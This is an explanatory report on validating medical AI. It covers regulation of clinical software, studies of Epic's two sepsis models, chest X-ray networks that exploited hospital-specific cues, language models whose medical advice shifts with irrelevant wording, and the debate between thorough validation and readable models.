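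The fourth criterion favours readable models, at least on paper, because a doctor can review the basis for an additive model's score but not for an opaque model's. The first criterion keeps image software under FDA review, but software that predicts from a table of laboratory values can be exempt. Additive models compete best with opaque ones on tabular data, so the FDA's review is lightest for the kind of software that is easiest to replace with a readable model.

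European law has no such exemption for software that a doctor can check. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess products in class IIa and above before they are sold, so a sepsis alarm would normally need outside assessment. The AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to medical devices from August 2028, and the Act will let makers agree changes in advance, much as the US plans do.

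### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the record software that many US hospitals use. In 2018 it added a model that estimates every patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour and can trigger an alert. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which the FDA had not authorised. The FDA's 2022 guidance later named sepsis alarms as an example of a medical device.

The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a logistic regression, which has a simple form, but doctors couldn't read it because Epic kept it secret. In Epic's own tests, it had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022).

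In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, whose patients Epic had not used to build it. The AUC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only about one in eight of those involved sepsis. Only 183 of the stays with alerts involved patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so staff had to respond to alerts in about 38 stays to find one such patient.

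Part of the gap came from differences in how sepsis and its onset were defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* explains that Epic had set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to recognise sepsis that doctors had already recognised.

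*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much late predictions improved the model's results by discarding more and more of them from the data on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases found | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
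| Before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. Some of the drop may be because the record contains fewer measurements early in a stay. But the model also used antibiotic orders as an input, and those reflect the doctor's judgment. Like the pneumonia models, it had learned from the treatment as well as the disease. A published list of its inputs would have made this easy to suspect.

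Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and found benefits for patients (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). One of these studies was a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, where emergency patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the alerts. The two sets of results are compatible because an alert that mostly repeats what a doctor suspects can still prompt somebody to act, and at MetroHealth it also went to pharmacists. Better outcomes from the alerts and workflow together matter more to patients than the score's accuracy, but they don't show that the score was accurate.

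The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. In a study of more than 800,000 visits to nine hospitals, it did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Very ill patients without sepsis can look much like patients with it.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, based on boosted trees. For this version, Epic adopted a current international definition of sepsis, which it said had not existed when it developed the first model (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). Hospitals can retrain the new version on their own patients' data.

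*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports on the updated model's performance over 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had retrained it. It beat the old version at every site and on every measure. It also had a new restriction, because its scores are unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count yet. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored those scores. They also excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis by then. The last column below counts those patients as missed.

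| Health system | AUC | Score needed to find 60% of cases | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases excluded | Share of all cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

MetroHealth had the best AUC but found a smaller share of all cases than Oregon or Emory, because more of its patients became septic before a reliable score was available. Each hospital needs its own test because a threshold that suits one may not suit another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have found far fewer than 60% of even the cases the model could score.

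Performance was worse for predicting sepsis within four hours of a given score. The AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and staff would have to check 24 to 69 alerts for each true one.

An average over all patients can also overstate how well a model performs. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham health system without showing doctors the scores. On the sepsis definition it was trained on, its AUC was 0.89 for all 198,494 visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. Two thirds of the visits were by people who went home without being admitted. Almost none of them had sepsis, and a model gets a good AUC by ranking them low. Distinguishing admitted patients who have sepsis from those who don't is harder and more useful.

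The new version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. The AUC on that definition didn't fall when Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures. But it fell to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before the first lactate test, another common sign that staff suspect sepsis.

Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan result.

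Removing all information about doctors' behaviour from a model may not be the right remedy. The tests a doctor orders, and how often, provide information about the patient, but ordering habits differ between hospitals. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) trained models on intensive-care patients who arrived on weekdays and tested them on weekend arrivals. A network that also learned to predict when tests would happen did better than models that ignored test timing. The result may not hold at a hospital with different doctors, which is a bigger change than a weekend at the same hospital.

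### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

The chest X-ray experiment described earlier, in which networks exploited a difference in pneumonia rates between two hospital systems, was part of a larger study published as *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). In that study, a network trained to identify which hospital system an image came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from both systems.

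Knowing which hospital system an image came from was very useful for predicting pneumonia in this data. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York but in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives an AUC of 0.861 without examining the lungs. A network trained on both collections reached 0.931 on held-out images from the same sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The Indiana result has a wide margin of error (0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

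The clues can be as small as the marker that technicians place on the film to show left or right, which differs in style and position between hospitals. No radiologist would regard the marker as evidence of pneumonia, but training a network only to reduce its errors does not prevent it from using the marker that way.

In 2020, many groups built networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They often took the images of infected patients from one source and the rest from another, so a network could separate the two groups by cues that identified the source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used explanation methods in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* to show that such networks relied on these cues. They also warn that a network can pass a test at a new hospital for the wrong reason if infected patients there also differ from the others in some irrelevant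 way, perhaps because staff X-ray them in bed.

### Language models and irrelevant wording

The FDA has authorised no device based on a language model, if Mesko's count is right, but doctors and patients use these models for medical advice. Since nobody can test every way of phrasing a complaint, researchers reword a message without changing its medical content and check whether the advice changes.

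In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) gave altered patient messages to GPT-4 (released in 2023), two sizes of Llama 3 (2024) and the medical model Palmyra-Med. They added typing errors and extra spaces, made the tone more anxious or dramatic, or changed the patient's gender. The models then recommended managing the problem at home about 7% to 9% more often. Dramatic language had the largest effect, so a frightened patient could get less care than a calm one with the same symptoms.

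Bedi and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer in 68 medical exam questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, got 9% fewer questions right after the change, and Llama 3.3, from December 2024, got 38% fewer right. The test used exam questions rather than patients, but a model that had worked out the original answer should have selected the new option.

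In early 2026 Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had launched that January. Doctors wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each in 16 variations. In borderline cases, the odds that the advice would change were about 12 times as high (margin of error about 4 to 37) if the message mentioned that a friend or relative thought the symptoms were nothing serious. The change was usually towards less urgent care. The patient's race and gender had no significant effect. The tool recognised classic emergencies, such as a stroke, but in about half of the emergencies it told patients to seek care later than they should.

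A relative's opinion is sometimes relevant, since someone who has watched the patient all day may know something. The test was also artificial, because a real user can answer follow-up questions. Newer models may do better on all three tests, but a hospital can't assume that they do. Vendors replace these models every few months, so the hospital would have to repeat the tests each time. The FDA's change plans deal with this problem for devices, but they don't cover a general chatbot that nobody has submitted for review.

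### Whether to ask for validation or for readable models

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine should put accuracy before explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still use lithium without fully understanding it. Medical theories about why a treatment should work have also often been wrong. London would protect patients by testing a system carefully for a specific task and refusing to use it for anything else.

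Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care*, reach a similar conclusion from the weaknesses of after-the-fact explanations. Like Rudin, they object that a heat map shows which part of an image influenced a network's output but not how the network used it, and they add that doctors tend to assume the network detected disease there. They recommend thorough validation instead, with explanations reserved mainly for developers and auditors.

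Rudin and Caruana want models that people can read without a separate explanation. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana says that every model trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for the model's purpose. He also says that many end users never want to look at the model and just want a red, yellow or green light. That leaves the people who build and approve the model to read it, and Ghassemi and colleagues say something similar about explanations.

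Experimental evidence supports keeping a model's workings out of view at the bedside. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate flat prices with the help of a model. Those who could see its workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because the extra detail distracted them. The participants weren't trained to examine models, so the result is weak evidence about a development team that has weeks to do so.

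The pneumonia case is the hardest for London and for Ghassemi and colleagues. The asthma rule improved scores on the held-out test, and it probably would have done so on an external test at another American hospital, since doctors there also send asthmatics to intensive care. Testing alone could have exposed the rule only through a trial that sent patients home, which the team thought unethical. London could answer that the networks had passed a test of predicting deaths under existing care, and that deciding whom to send home is another task. That answer leads to the right decision, but someone first has to notice that the tasks differ, and the team noticed because they could read the rule about asthma.

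Epic's first sepsis model already had a readable form, and publishing it would have revealed that its inputs included antibiotic orders. But nobody could have predicted from its weights that it would miss two thirds of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Finding that out required a test on local patients, and hundreds of hospitals had installed the model before anyone published such a test.

For X-rays, no equally accurate readable model was available. A test at a third hospital revealed the loss of accuracy, and explanation methods helped find its cause. If DeGrave and colleagues are right that a shortcut can still work at a new hospital, neither the test nor the explanation methods would have been enough alone.

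IDx-DR is London's best example, because its authorisation rested on a trial in the clinics where it would be used. But the system is only partly opaque. Its designers built separate detectors for the kinds of damage that eye doctors look for, such as small haemorrhages, and combined the detectors' results. This design makes the device less likely to rely on a mark left by the camera, though the trial didn't test that directly.

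Caruana gives an example in which both approaches fail. If a hospital gives aspirin every day to every patient with a certain heart disease, its records contain no patients with that disease who went without aspirin. A held-out test can't measure what aspirin does for these patients, and a readable model has no curve for it. To learn whether some of them could safely stop, a doctor has to find patients elsewhere who did, or run a trial.
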